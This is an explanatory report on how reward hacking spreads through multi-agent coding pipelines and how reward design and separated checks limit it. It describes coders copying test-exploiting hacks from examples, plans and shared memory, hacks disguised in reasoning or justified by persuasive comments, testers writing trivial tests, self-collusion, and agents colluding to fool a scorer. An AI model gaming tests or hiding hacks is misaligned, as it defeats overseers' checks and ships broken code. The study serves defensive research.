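A second experiment added feedback. If the first attempt failed, the coder received the test output and could revise its code for up to eight rounds. The table gives the rates of confirmed hacks when the examples came from the Qwen source.

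| Receiving coder | First attempt, 3 examples | First attempt, 10 examples | After a failure, 3 examples | After a failure, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 26.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 48.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 24.9% |

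The columns for first attempts cover all submissions, while those for feedback cover only the problems where the first attempt failed. Claude Opus 4.7's lower rates after a failure don't mean that feedback made it more honest, because whenever it hacked on its first attempt, it passed, and that problem never reached the feedback stage. GPT-5.5's rates after a failure are imprecise, with a standard deviation of 9 to 10 percentage points across three repetitions, but testing only its first attempts would have made it seem almost immune to hacking.

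Claude Sonnet 4.6's results suggest that the bad examples and the failure had a combined effect. When shown hacked examples, it rarely copied a hack on its first attempt, but its rate rose above 10% after a failure. In another experiment, it had up to 16 attempts with feedback but no hacked examples, and it produced no confirmed hacks. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this comparison is not conclusive.

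Copying on a first attempt could be innocent. The prompt told coders that the testing program would load any extra files they created, so a file that changed the reported results could look like a normal part of the team's setup. Hu and colleagues think this helps explain why hacks from the Qwen source spread more than those from the Gemma source, which often submitted little more than a command to stop. With the Gemma source, Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 15% and 19%. Metric gaming is a more likely explanation after a failure, when the coder has both the result of its own failed code and an example of something that passed.

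### Plans and shared memory

A plan can pass on a hack even if it contains no code. Hu and colleagues trained two source models as coders, then gave them the planner's role and asked for plans in plain language. The Qwen source proposed a hack in about 72% of its plans and nearly always stated the hack's purpose openly. The Gemma source proposed one in 31% of its plans and presented nearly a third of those hacks as legitimate steps.

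Some coders that ignored hacked examples followed hacked plans. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost never copied a hack from the Qwen source's code. When the same source wrote a plan and the coders had one attempt to carry it out, they produced confirmed hacks on 16.0% and 12.9% of problems, respectively. The rates rose to 40.9% and 37.2% when the planner could revise its plan after each failure, partly because a problem counted if any of up to 16 attempts produced a hack. Neither coder produced any confirmed hacks with a planner that had no special training.

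Claude Opus 4.7 showed the reverse pattern, hacking on 6.4% to 10.4% of problems when it worked from the Qwen source's plans, far less than when it read the source's code. Perhaps cheating is easier to recognise when a plan openly describes it than when it appears as an unfamiliar file in another agent's solution. The weaker coders may have followed the plans because their prompt told them to. (API filters prevented the researchers from testing GPT-5.5 at scale in this experiment.) A team that tests its coder with bad examples therefore can't assume the coder will handle bad plans the same way.

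Shared memory also spread hacks, though less than direct examples did. The source and another coder solved the same 12 problems one after another, and a program added their code and test results to a memory that the other coder could consult. With the Qwen source, 28.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, as were 14.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of GPT-5.5's. These rates were probably lower because the memory started empty and also included the other coder's own work.

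### When a rare hack becomes common

A hack can outlast the agent that introduced it. Hu and colleagues tested chains of six coders, all running the same model. Only the first coder saw the source's work, and each later coder saw passing submissions from the one before it. On the full set of problems, other passing solutions generally diluted the hacks. But hacks persisted in several chains when the researchers used only hard problems, which the model solved in at most half of its attempts when working alone. When Gemini 3.1 Pro coders started from the Gemma source's work on these problems, hacks became much more common along the chain.

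The researchers explain the effect of difficulty with a propagation factor:

R = kθ / u

Here *k* is the number of examples each coder sees, θ is the chance that a coder produces a hack when exactly one of its examples contains a hack, and *u* is the chance that a coder passes without a confirmed hack when none of its examples contains one.

To derive the formula, suppose that a small share *x* of one coder's passing submissions are hacks. The next coder sees *k* of those submissions, so the chance that at least one is a hack is about *kx*. It produces a new hack in a fraction of about *kθx* of its attempts and passes without one in a fraction of about *u*. Hacks then make up about *kθx/u* of the passing submissions it hands on, which is R times the earlier share *x*. Rare hacks become rarer if R is below 1 and more common if it is above 1.

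Suppose each coder sees five examples and has a 10% chance of adopting a hack from one bad example. On easy tasks, where a coder passes without hacking 80% of the time, R is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. On hard tasks, where it passes without hacking 30% of the time, R is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If 1% of passing submissions are hacks at first, the share after three more coders is about 0.2% on the easy tasks and 4.6% on the hard ones. The share grows on the hard tasks because the coder, though equally likely to copy a hack, produces fewer other passing solutions to dilute the hacks.

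More examples can also raise R above 1. With ten examples instead of five and the same θ, R on the easy tasks would be 1.25. But a single bad example might have less influence among nine good ones, which would lower θ.

Hu and colleagues estimated R for two models, and the estimates matched what happened in the chains. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, R was below 1 and hacks became rarer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example contained comments justifying the hack, and below 1 when it didn't.

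The coders in the chains wrote these justifications themselves. Later coders justified their hacks more often, and Claude Opus 4.8, as judge, rated their comments as more persuasive. Selection may explain this, because a coder is more likely to copy a hack that comes with a convincing justification, and it can copy the justification too. The later hacks also spread more easily to other models. Confirmed hacks made up 15.6% of Qwen3-235B's submissions when it saw ten examples from the original Gemma source, and 87.1% when it saw ten from the sixth Gemini coder in a chain.

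To test whether dilution mattered, the researchers added solutions that had passed the strict evaluator to Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains. The formula predicted that rare hacks would stop spreading once added solutions made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. Hacks became more common with no added solutions, persisted when added solutions made up 36% of candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%. The researchers ran only three chains at each level, but they varied only the share of added solutions, so the results are good evidence for the dilution explanation.

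The formula describes only hacks that are still rare. A value below 1 doesn't rule out growth once hacks are common, because a coder that sees several hacked examples may be much more likely to hack too. The formula also assumes that θ stays the same from one coder to the next, which isn't true if their excuses become more persuasive.

### Choosing a coder and merging solutions

An orchestrator can increase the influence of a hack without adopting it. In the routing experiment, an orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four coders (one source and three clean). It saw their earlier code, their pass rates under the lenient evaluator, and labels for their size and cost. Its instructions were to get as many problems as possible solved correctly at a reasonable cost.

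Several of the tested orchestrators chose the source more often than an ordinary version of the same model in an otherwise identical team. This also happened when the researchers removed the size and cost labels. The orchestrators could have read the hacked code, but many seem to have relied more on the pass record. If coders also share their work, each extra job the source gets gives the others more hacked examples to copy.

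In other pipelines, several coders solve the same problem and one agent writes a final version from their work. Hu and colleagues showed this agent four candidates, one from a source and three from clean coders, and labelled each as passed or failed. On problems where the source's candidate and at least one clean candidate had passed, fewer than 1% of the final versions were confirmed hacks, whichever model did the merging.

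The results were worse when only the source had passed. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a confirmed hack 23.1% of the time with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 34.5% and 12.8% of the time, respectively, and several other models never did. As in the chains, hacks got through most often when honest passes were scarce. If only one of the payment team's four coders passes a test, the orchestrator has more reason to inspect that pass than if all four had passed.

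### What review prevented

The researchers tested two kinds of review on the pipeline in which the Qwen source wrote the plans. In the first, the coder had to check its own work before submitting it and rewrite anything that exploited the tests instead of solving the problem. This reduced hacking by every coder they tested, but most of them still produced some confirmed hacks.

In the second, a separate verifier accepted or rejected the code. Verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers let more through when told that the code had passed all its tests. This is a problem when a reviewer works after a tester, because the reviewer usually has this information. Verifiers who were told about the pass also generally accepted more hacks from commercial models than from open ones, perhaps because the commercial models disguised their hacks better.

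In another version, the verifier explained each rejection and the coder tried again, with up to four rejections per problem. Every verifier reduced the number of hacks the pipeline delivered, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But Hu and colleagues confirmed by hand that even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. The researchers counted each wrongful rejection even if the pipeline later delivered a good solution, so some of these errors only added extra rounds of work.

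Wrongful rejections can also help hacks spread. If a verifier checks everything that one coder passes to the next, the propagation factor becomes R times the verifier's acceptance rate for hacks, divided by its acceptance rate for other passing submissions. If R is 3.40 and the verifier accepts 25% of hacks and 90% of the rest, the factor is 3.40 × 0.25/0.90, or about 0.94, so rare hacks decline. If it accepts only 50% of the rest, the factor is 1.70 and rare hacks spread, because the verifier has rejected too many of the solutions that would have diluted them.

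Reading a coder's reasoning can't replace checking its code. In the confirmed hacks the researchers examined, the Gemma source's written reasoning never revealed the trick, and the Qwen source's reasoning hid or disguised it about 30% of the time.

### Roles that react to each other

Agents can also make the result worse without copying anything, if they have different goals and keep changing each other's work. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) models two agents that take turns revising one answer. On each turn, an agent moves the answer a small step towards its own fixed target. The answer eventually settles at a compromise that misses both targets, and further turns don't improve it.

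Suppose the payment team keeps the crude rule that blocks a second charge of the same amount, and two agents take turns adjusting how long the rule applies. The first is scored on preventing double charges and aims for 60 seconds, while the second is scored on accepting orders and aims for 10. If both pull equally hard toward their targets, they settle at about 35 seconds. If the first pulls four times as hard, they settle at about 50, which is 10 seconds from the first agent's target and 40 from the second's. Each agent misses its target by the gap between the two targets multiplied by the other agent's share of the total pull. No time limit gives the owners what they want, because the sound fix is to identify orders by number, which doesn't require one.

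When two agents shape an answer with many parts, one may have more influence over some parts and the other over the rest. Each agent then misses its own target by the most on the parts where the other has the strongest influence. In Cosentino and colleagues' simulations, the errors also grew as the angle between the two objectives widened.

In the model, the compromise disappears if one agent gives up its fixed target and instead chooses, on each turn, the temporary target that would best correct the other agent's answer. This helper needs to know how the other agent responds to errors, but not what its goal is. The other agent then reaches its target faster than it could alone. For the payment team, this would be an improvement only if that target matched what the owners wanted.

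The agents in this model solve small regression problems by following a mathematical rule. Most were tiny networks trained to do this. The researchers also used GPT-5-mini, but their prompt gave it the formula for each step. Agents that argue in words might persuade each other or give in, so the model is more useful for explaining why repeated revision may not help than for predicting what answer a real team will reach.

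Agents that can change the rules they work under may never settle into stable behavior. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical example of a retailer with two agents, one scored on having products in stock and the other on limiting the money tied up in unsold goods. The inventory agent orders three months of extra stock, so the cash-flow agent delays its orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical, so the cash-flow agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

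The retailer loses its bulk discounts and has random shortages and surpluses. Both agents supposedly still meet their metrics, which is doubtful because shortages should lower the inventory agent's score and surpluses should lower the cash-flow agent's. The escalation is more plausible, because each move is a sensible response to the one before. Something similar could happen if the payment team scored its reviewer on defects flagged and its coder on changes approved. The reviewer might flag more trivial defects, and the coder might split its work into changes so small that no one notices they have made the shop refuse honest orders.

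Agents facing the same scorer can also cooperate to fool it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on a shared message board, and many worked together on ways to trick an automated scorer.

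## Rewards for roles that are trained together

When developers train a coder and a tester together, each role's behaviour can change the other's reward. The tester's tests may determine the coder's reward, and the coder's mistakes may determine the tester's. If the reward rule is badly chosen, both roles can learn a shortcut that neither had at the start.

### One coder, one tester and five rules

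Suppose half of the payment coder's fixes are sound and half are crude ones that refuse a second ticket. The tester can write an empty test, which every fix passes, or a sound test, which only the sound fixes pass. It can also write a wrong test, which requires a charge of $41 for a $40 ticket, so every fix fails. The table gives the tester's average reward for each choice.

| Type of reward | Rule | Empty test | Sound test | Wrong test |
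|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, from the tester's own test | Both roles earn 1 when the code passes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opposed | The coder earns 1 for a pass, the tester 1 for a failure | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Local | The tester earns 1 if a program known to be correct passes its test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared, from the release | Both roles earn 1 if a sound fix goes out and lose 1 if a crude one does | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
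| Mixed | The tester earns the local reward plus the release reward | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The tester earns the most reward by writing an empty test when both roles are rewarded for every pass, and by writing a wrong test when it is rewarded for every failure. These two rules use only what the pair produces. The other three need an outside source of truth, such as a correct program or knowledge of which releases were sound. Even then, the local reward doesn't distinguish an empty test from a sound one.

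### Rewarding tests that separate good code from bad

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a training method that derives the tester's reward from how people use generated tests. People often generate many programs and many tests, then keep the program that passes the most tests. CURE bases the tester's reward on how often a correct program would pass more tests than an incorrect one.

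In their model, a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. Let *p* be the share of tests that are correct, *a* the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes an incorrect test. The quantity to maximise is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

A correct program passes a share *p* of the tests and an incorrect one passes pa + (1 − p)b, so μ is the gap between their pass rates. If μ is above zero, the chance that the correct program fails to pass more tests than the incorrect one falls toward zero as the number of tests *m* grows, at least as fast as roughly e^(−μ²m/8). Doubling μ cuts the number of tests needed for the same guarantee to a quarter. Empty tests have p = 1 and a = 1, so μ is zero. If every test is wrong, μ is −b, which is never positive.

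CURE turns this into a reward for a single test by running the test on a batch of programs. A test that every correct program passes earns 1 for each incorrect program it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program loses 1 for each incorrect program it accepts.

Suppose a batch has four sound fixes and six crude ones. A test that requires the second ticket to go through earns 6. A test that requires the shop to refuse it rejects the sound fixes and passes the crude ones, so it loses 6. The empty test and the $41 test both earn 0. But training compares each reward with the batch average, so it still somewhat reinforces an empty test if most of the other tests lose points. The rule also needs at least one correct program in the batch to expose a test that rejects everything.

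CURE needs no reference program. It counts a program as correct if the program passes all the tests supplied with the problem. The coder's reward comes from the same supplied tests, so a lenient tester can't inflate it. But gaps in those tests can distort the rewards. If none of them includes two identical orders, the crude fix counts as correct, and a generated test that rightly rejects it earns nothing or loses points.

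For models that reason at length before answering, CURE adds a reward for brevity. The first step of the conversion replaces the reward of each test that scored above average with a score based on length, which is negative for answers longer than the median. At that step, a test that catches six crude fixes earns no more than an equally long one that catches fewer, provided both had above-average rewards. Answers got shorter during training, and the resulting 4-billion-parameter model still outperformed the one it started from, so any harm to the tests was too small to cancel the gains.

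With two larger models, CURE improved the accuracy of generated code by 5.3%, and by 9.0% when generated tests were used to choose among several programs. These figures measure task performance. Wang and colleagues also warn that rewarding a test only because every correct program passes it would encourage trivial tests. This follows from the form of the reward, as in the local row of the table.

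*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses one model to write both programs and inputs meant to crash them, with no expected answers. An input counts as good if some programs crash or time out on it and others don't. The model earns nothing for an input that no program fails on, which counts as bad, or for one that every program fails on, which the system discards because it may be invalid.

This means the tester misses mistakes that don't cause a crash. The crude payment fix returns False without crashing, so no input of this kind would expose it. ACE still depends on supplied tests to catch such errors when it selects programs for the coder's training. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, ACE solved 38.9% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt and CURE solved 33.5%. On the simpler MBPP problems, CURE was slightly ahead, with 29.5% to 28.8%.

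### Two models with opposed rewards

CURE and ACE use one model as both coder and tester. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that this becomes dangerous once the tester can read the code it is testing. The model could then write trivial tests, because the reward it gains when its code passes makes up for the reward it loses as a tester. They call this self-collusion and prevent it by training two separate models with opposed rewards.

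The coder earns more for each test it passes. At first, the tester earns

½V + ½(1 − P)

where V is the share of its tests that are valid and P is the share of usable tests that the code passes. To check validity, a program runs each test on a reference solution. If the test's expected answer is wrong, the program lowers V but corrects the answer and keeps the test.

In the payment example, a test that every fix passes earns ½. A sound test earns ¾ on average, because half of the fixes fail it. The program would correct the $41 test to $40, and every fix would then pass, so the tester would earn nothing. The validity check removes the incentive to give wrong answers, which a purely opposed reward creates.

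The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier code failed. Once a problem has entries there, the coder's reward averages its pass rates on old and new tests, so undoing an earlier fix lowers its reward. The tester then gets a higher reward if its new tests are harder for the code than the old ones.

A single model might collude if it received the sum of both initial rewards, P + ½V + ½(1 − P), which simplifies to ½ + ½V + ½P. Valid tests that every program passes maximise this sum. But if training gives each output only its own role's reward, as in CURE, the code's success does not directly increase the reward for a weak test.

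Wang and colleagues don't measure self-collusion, because the single-model system they compare with Code-A1 is prevented from colluding by having no access to the code when it writes tests. In another experiment, they stopped Code-A1's tester from reading the code. The smallest coder then averaged 55.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for the single-model system and 57.0% for the full Code-A1. Most of Code-A1's benefit therefore seems to come from letting the tester read the code rather than from using separate models, although separate models may be what makes that access safe.

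The paper's best evidence about gaming comes from varying the weight on validity in the tester's reward while keeping the starting model and training problems fixed. When validity was the whole reward, the tester settled on trivial tests, and the coder's reward was inflated. When validity had no weight, training became unstable, and a combined score for valid and fault-detecting tests fell from 7.14 to 3.94. The first result is a Goodhart effect that appeared during training, because the tester could satisfy its metric with tests that no longer challenged the coder.

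The tester sometimes learned to find bugs that people had missed. In one problem, the coder had to list every distinct set of three numbers that adds up to a target. Its program listed some sets twice, but passed all the human-written tests. After training, the tester tried the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposes the repetition.

Across the benchmark, though, training the tester against the coder didn't clearly make its tests better at catching bugs. With five tests per problem, Code-A1's testers had lower mutation scores than the single-model testers at all three model sizes, for example 53.1% against 55.6% at the largest. Their combined scores were slightly higher because more of their tests were valid. Code-A1's coders also had only a small advantage at the largest size, averaging 70.7% against 70.4% for coders trained on human-written tests.

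Code-A1 needs a correct program for every training problem, so the shop's owners could use this method only on problems that somebody has already solved. They couldn't use it on the payment bug, because the correct program would be the fix they don't yet have.

### Adding a reward for the team

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, use a mixed reward:

role's reward = α × team reward + local reward

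For a coder and tester, the team reward is the program's pass rate on supplied tests. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code, so it largely duplicates the team reward. The tester's local reward is the share of its tests that a reference program passes. α was set to 1 and not tuned.

The tester's local reward does not include catching faults. This is a case of the multitask problem, in which a strong reward for a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. The team reward, weighted by α, is supposed to compensate. Suppose an easy test is always valid and leaves the program's final pass rate at 60%. A demanding test is valid only 70% of the time, but the coder learns enough from it to raise the pass rate to 80%. With α at 1, the easy test earns 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and the demanding one earns 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The tester will prefer the easy test unless α is above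 1.5.

The training method may weaken the team reward further. At each turn, it samples four candidate answers from one role, scores them, and compares each score with the average of the four. The published algorithm computes these scores before the next agent responds. If all four tests are scored against the same program, they get the same team reward, and subtracting the average cancels it out. The tester would then learn only from validity. The system also continues with the highest-scoring candidate, so an easy test could reach the coder.

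Zhao and colleagues report gains in task performance. Coding accuracy rose by an average of 3.87 to 7.62 percentage points, and accuracy on some long planning tasks reached at least 96%, compared with 14% to 47% for a single trained agent. A tester that writes easy tests could go unnoticed in these results if the coder improves anyway.

In *MAS-OPD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of mixed reward with several alternatives. In their version, 20% of the tester's local reward depends on the test running properly and 80% on the reference program giving the expected answer, so again no part depends on finding a fault. They point out that no experiment shows whether a minor check should count for 10% or 15%, so such weights reflect a designer's opinion.

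Their own method uses no rewards. The coder and tester write their answers, and a larger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the model that wrote it did. To keep the roles distinct, the teacher does this calculation twice for a tester's answer, once in the tester role and once in the coder role, and training gives extra weight to tokens that are more likely in the tester role. When the coder and tester disagree, a program uses reference solutions to find out which one was wrong, and only the teacher receives the result.

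The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two coding benchmarks by teams of 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, 1.7B | APPS, 1.7B | LiveCodeBench, 4B | APPS, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, role prompts only | 20.7 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 33.6 |
| CURE | 17.0 | 15.3 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Shared reward only | 21.3 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| Mixed reward | 22.6 | 21.2 | 28.2 | 37.9 |
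| MAS-OPD | 27.8 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 41.7 |

CURE is the only method here that rewards the tester for rejecting faulty code, yet it did worse than the mixed reward in every column, and with the smaller models it did worse than no training. Closing a loophole in the tester's reward therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better team. The results don't prove that CURE's reward is inferior, because CURE also trains one model to play both roles, while the other methods train two models.

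MAS-OPD did best, helped by a 14-billion-parameter teacher that the other methods lacked. MAS-OPD gives the tester no score that it could raise by writing an empty test. But if the teacher tends to write weak tests, its students will learn to write them too.

Besides task performance, Zhong and colleagues measured whether the coder and tester, when they disagreed, each revised a wrong answer and kept a right one. Teams trained without the program's verdicts often stuck to wrong answers. Training with the verdicts reduced this mistake and also made roles less likely to abandon right answers. Both mistakes are failures of coordination, and they don't show whether any role was gaming a metric.

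### Free-riding in teams

A shared reward removes the conflict between a role's score and the team's result, but it can leave a role with little incentive to contribute. Bengt Holmstrom analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for people who share their joint output and can't observe one another's effort.

Suppose a careful test carries a penalty of 3 for the tester and adds 4 to the team's result, for a net gain of 1. If the coder and tester split the result equally, the tester receives only 2 of the extra 4 and does better by staying idle. It comes out ahead only if its share is more than three quarters. If the coder faces the same choice about a careful repair, it also needs more than three quarters, so no split makes careful work worthwhile for both.

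Holmstrom proved a general version of this. When each member's effort adds smoothly to the output, no rule that divides exactly what the team produces can make everyone choose the efficient effort. Each member would have to receive the full value of any extra output, which is impossible if they share it. One solution is an outsider who pays everyone in full if the output reaches a target and keeps the output if it doesn't.

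A training reward isn't money, so developers can avoid this limit more easily by crediting the whole extra 4 to the tester and the same 4 to the coder. The tester's reward then outweighs its effort, which removes Holmstrom's reason for free-riding.

A practical problem remains because the tester's reward also depends on the coder's work. Suppose a careful test adds 3 points to the reward on average, while differences in the coder's work make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 10. It would take about 90 attempts with careful tests and 90 without for the 3-point difference to reach two standard errors. Until then, training will often reinforce an idle tester because the coder did well, or discourage a careful one because the coder did badly.

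In Malenfant's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help its partner even though helping would have disadvantaged it only slightly. This was the kind of free-riding Holmstrom described. But nobody had trained the agents on the experiment's reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether training agents on a full shared reward makes them idle.

The comparison in *MAS-OPD* comes closer to answering that question. With the smaller models, training on the shared reward alone lowered the team's scores on three of six coding and mathematics benchmarks. Across both sizes, the mixed reward did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Noisy credit could explain this, but the two training algorithms also differed in other ways, and the scores don't show how much each role contributed. A more direct check would be to replace the trained tester with one that does nothing, since an unchanged team result would mean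 the trained tester wasn't contributing.

### Paying each role for the difference it makes

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer built a reward on the same comparison in their work on collective intelligence around 2000. Under a difference reward, an agent receives the team's result minus the result the team would have had without its contribution:

D = G(whole team) − G(team without this agent)

If the shop's result is worth 10 with the tester and 7 without it, the tester earns 3. The coder might earn the full 10, because there would be no fix without the coder. These rewards can add up to more than the result is worth, 13 in this case, because they aren't shares of it.

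The second term, the result without the tester, doesn't depend on what the tester does, so anything that raises the tester's reward raises the team's result by the same amount, as with a shared reward. The difference reward is also less noisy than the shared one. If the coder does unusually well, and the result is 14 with the tester but would have been 11 without it, the tester still gets 3. A tester that writes an empty test gets 0 if the comparison is with releasing the code unchecked.

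A normal run doesn't show what the pipeline would have produced without a given agent. Developers can run the job again without that agent, but a team of five roles then needs five extra runs for every attempt. A single rerun may also be misleading, because language models give different answers each time. If each run's result varies independently with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8, almost as large as the tester's contribution of 3. Averaging eight runs with the tester and eight without reduces this to 1, but it takes 16 runs to value one role's work.

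Starting each rerun at the handoff to the tester saves some of this computation and keeps the coder's earlier work the same. Shen, Gong and colleagues trained a supervisor for a question-answering team in much this way, using final answers with and without its intervention. Developers could also avoid the reruns by training a model to predict the missing result, but the roles might learn to exploit the model's errors.

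"Without the tester" can have more than one meaning. If the pipeline can't release anything without a test, the outcome without the tester is worth 0, so even an empty test earns credit for the whole release. This doesn't change which test earns the most, since every test has the same amount subtracted. But the scores would badly mislead owners who used them to decide which role to remove.

A difference reward also does not fix a bad measure of the team's result. If that measure, G, is the share of visible tests passed, a tester that deletes the failing test gets full credit for the rise in G.

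### Tuning prompts while the weights stay fixed

Many teams can't retrain the models they use, but they can rewrite the role prompts and keep the versions that score better. They face the same credit assignment problem, because a poor final result doesn't show which role's prompt to change.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, use the final score as the objective but choose which prompts to rewrite by judging each role. A language model rates the quality of an agent's messages and their contribution to the group. In the experiments, the system rewrote the prompts of the two lowest-rated roles. It could therefore rewrite the prompt of a helpful role that was rated poorly and keep the prompt of a role that argued well for a wrong answer.

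In one training method, the component that combines the agents' answers after each round loses credit only if its answer was wrong and at least one agent had the right one. This avoids penalizing it for a mistake it had no chance to correct.

The method beat the original prompts in 20 of 24 comparisons on multiple-choice questions and did worse in the other four. The largest gain was 9.5 percentage points, on medical questions. Li and colleagues nevertheless say that accuracy improved consistently. The results show that assigning blame to individual roles can often help the whole team, but they don't include a check for roles that learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

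In *Optimizing LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Textual Feedback*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) start from feedback on the whole product. Their agents write software from a description, and a critic scores it on one of five qualities, such as functionality, documentation or how fully its tests cover the description. A language model reads the criticism and the agents' messages, picks the roles responsible, and explains what each did wrong. Another step rewrites those roles' prompts. Rewriting all of these prompts reliably beat the alternatives, but rewriting only one at a time didn't.

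Credit here is based on the whole result, but that result is scored on only one quality at a time. Tuning prompts for documentation, for example, doesn't reward preserving functionality. The tasks also have no reference solutions, and the same critic guides the tuning and scores the final test. A higher score could therefore mean that the software is better or that the prompts have been fitted to the critic's scoring.

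One advantage of tuned prompts over tuned weights is that people can read them. If the payment tester's new prompt included an instruction to avoid tests that the current code fails, the owners could spot the problem before running the pipeline again.

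## Separating the work from the checks

The payment team can change which agents control the checks instead of changing rewards or prompts. Companies do something similar when they prevent an employee who requests a payment from also approving it, a practice called separation of duties. In a pipeline, the team must decide who writes the checks, when they become fixed, who may change them, who sees their content, and who decides on release. One weak choice can undo the others. For example, a separate tester gives little protection if the coder can edit its tests.

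### A worked design

*CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites a whole program in another programming language. The people running it supply independently written acceptance tests before the work starts. A translator agent writes the new code and some tests of its own. A validator agent runs both sets of tests but writes no code. When something fails, the translator receives the pass and failure counts and a diagnosis of the cause, but not the acceptance tests. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next and when the run ends.

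The translator's own tests help it find bugs, but they are weak evidence that its code is correct, because the translator can get the code to pass by weakening the tests instead of improving the code.

Across nine programs, CodeMeepo passed 1,334 of 1,348 acceptance tests. The best alternative, another multi-agent system using the same model, passed 1,129. The widest gap was on a program that manages optical modules in network switches, where CodeMeepo passed all 105 tests and the alternative passed 53.

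These results don't show how much the separation contributed. CodeMeepo also works in small milestones and checks the finished program for missing parts, and Habibi and colleagues didn't run it without the separation. They also scored it on the same tests that had guided its repairs, so we can't tell how well it would do on new ones.

After the pipeline had worked through the full test suite for the network program, another agent checked for missing parts by comparing the old and new code. It found four behaviours that no test covered, including a short wait after someone plugs in a module. The pipeline added all four to its plan, but a team that relied on the test score would have missed them.

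### Who writes the checks

A coder that misreads the request can repeat the mistake in its tests, so the tests pass. A separate tester can catch this mistake if it works from the request rather than from the coder's explanation.

Sion and April set out five principles for independent evidence:

- The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence.
- The verifier writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code.
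- The builder receives examples that fail, but not the tests.
- The verifier doesn't repair the code, because it would then have a builder's incentives.
- The final report lists what nobody verified, and a person decides on release.

They also distinguish three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation or files, and perhaps uses a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's loop can't start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence means the verifier's objective doesn't depend on the builder's success.

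Sion and April tested technical independence on three small services with 46 planted faults. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, while a verifier using the same model in a fresh context detected 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34.

One of the services took payments and used a key to recognise retries, as the payment team's sound fix does with the order number. The builder correctly tied the key to the customer but never tested this, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the key to the login session instead.

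This experiment comes closer than CodeMeepo's to isolating the effect of separation, but the verifier also did more work. It used about 126,000 extra tokens per service and received up to six undetected mutants to write tests for, while the builder received none. A verifier that worked only from the specification detected 90.6%, so access to the mutants doesn't explain the whole improvement. A fairer comparison would give the builder the same budget and mutants for a second round of testing.

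Using a different model for the verifier didn't help. A verifier based on GPT-5.5 detected 85.1% of the faults, fewer than the one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder's own model. GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. The main reason to use a second model is that two agents built on the same model may misread a request in the same way. The experiment couldn't test whether a second model helps with this, because the builder's programs were all correct.

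Shared errors do occur elsewhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors if they come from the same developer or share an architecture, and also if they are more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which together were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives the same figure:

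n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than five independent ones.

A vague request can mislead agents whatever model they use. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs that agents wrote from one specification. It found 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the errors were independent, and traced the faults to a few weak points in the specification. Majority voting among the programs still reduced failures. But if the owners' request doesn't mention identical orders, a new tester will probably miss them too.

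A separate tester also has to be good at testing, which isn't the same skill as coding. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, 87.1% of the time. But only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

### When the checks become fixed

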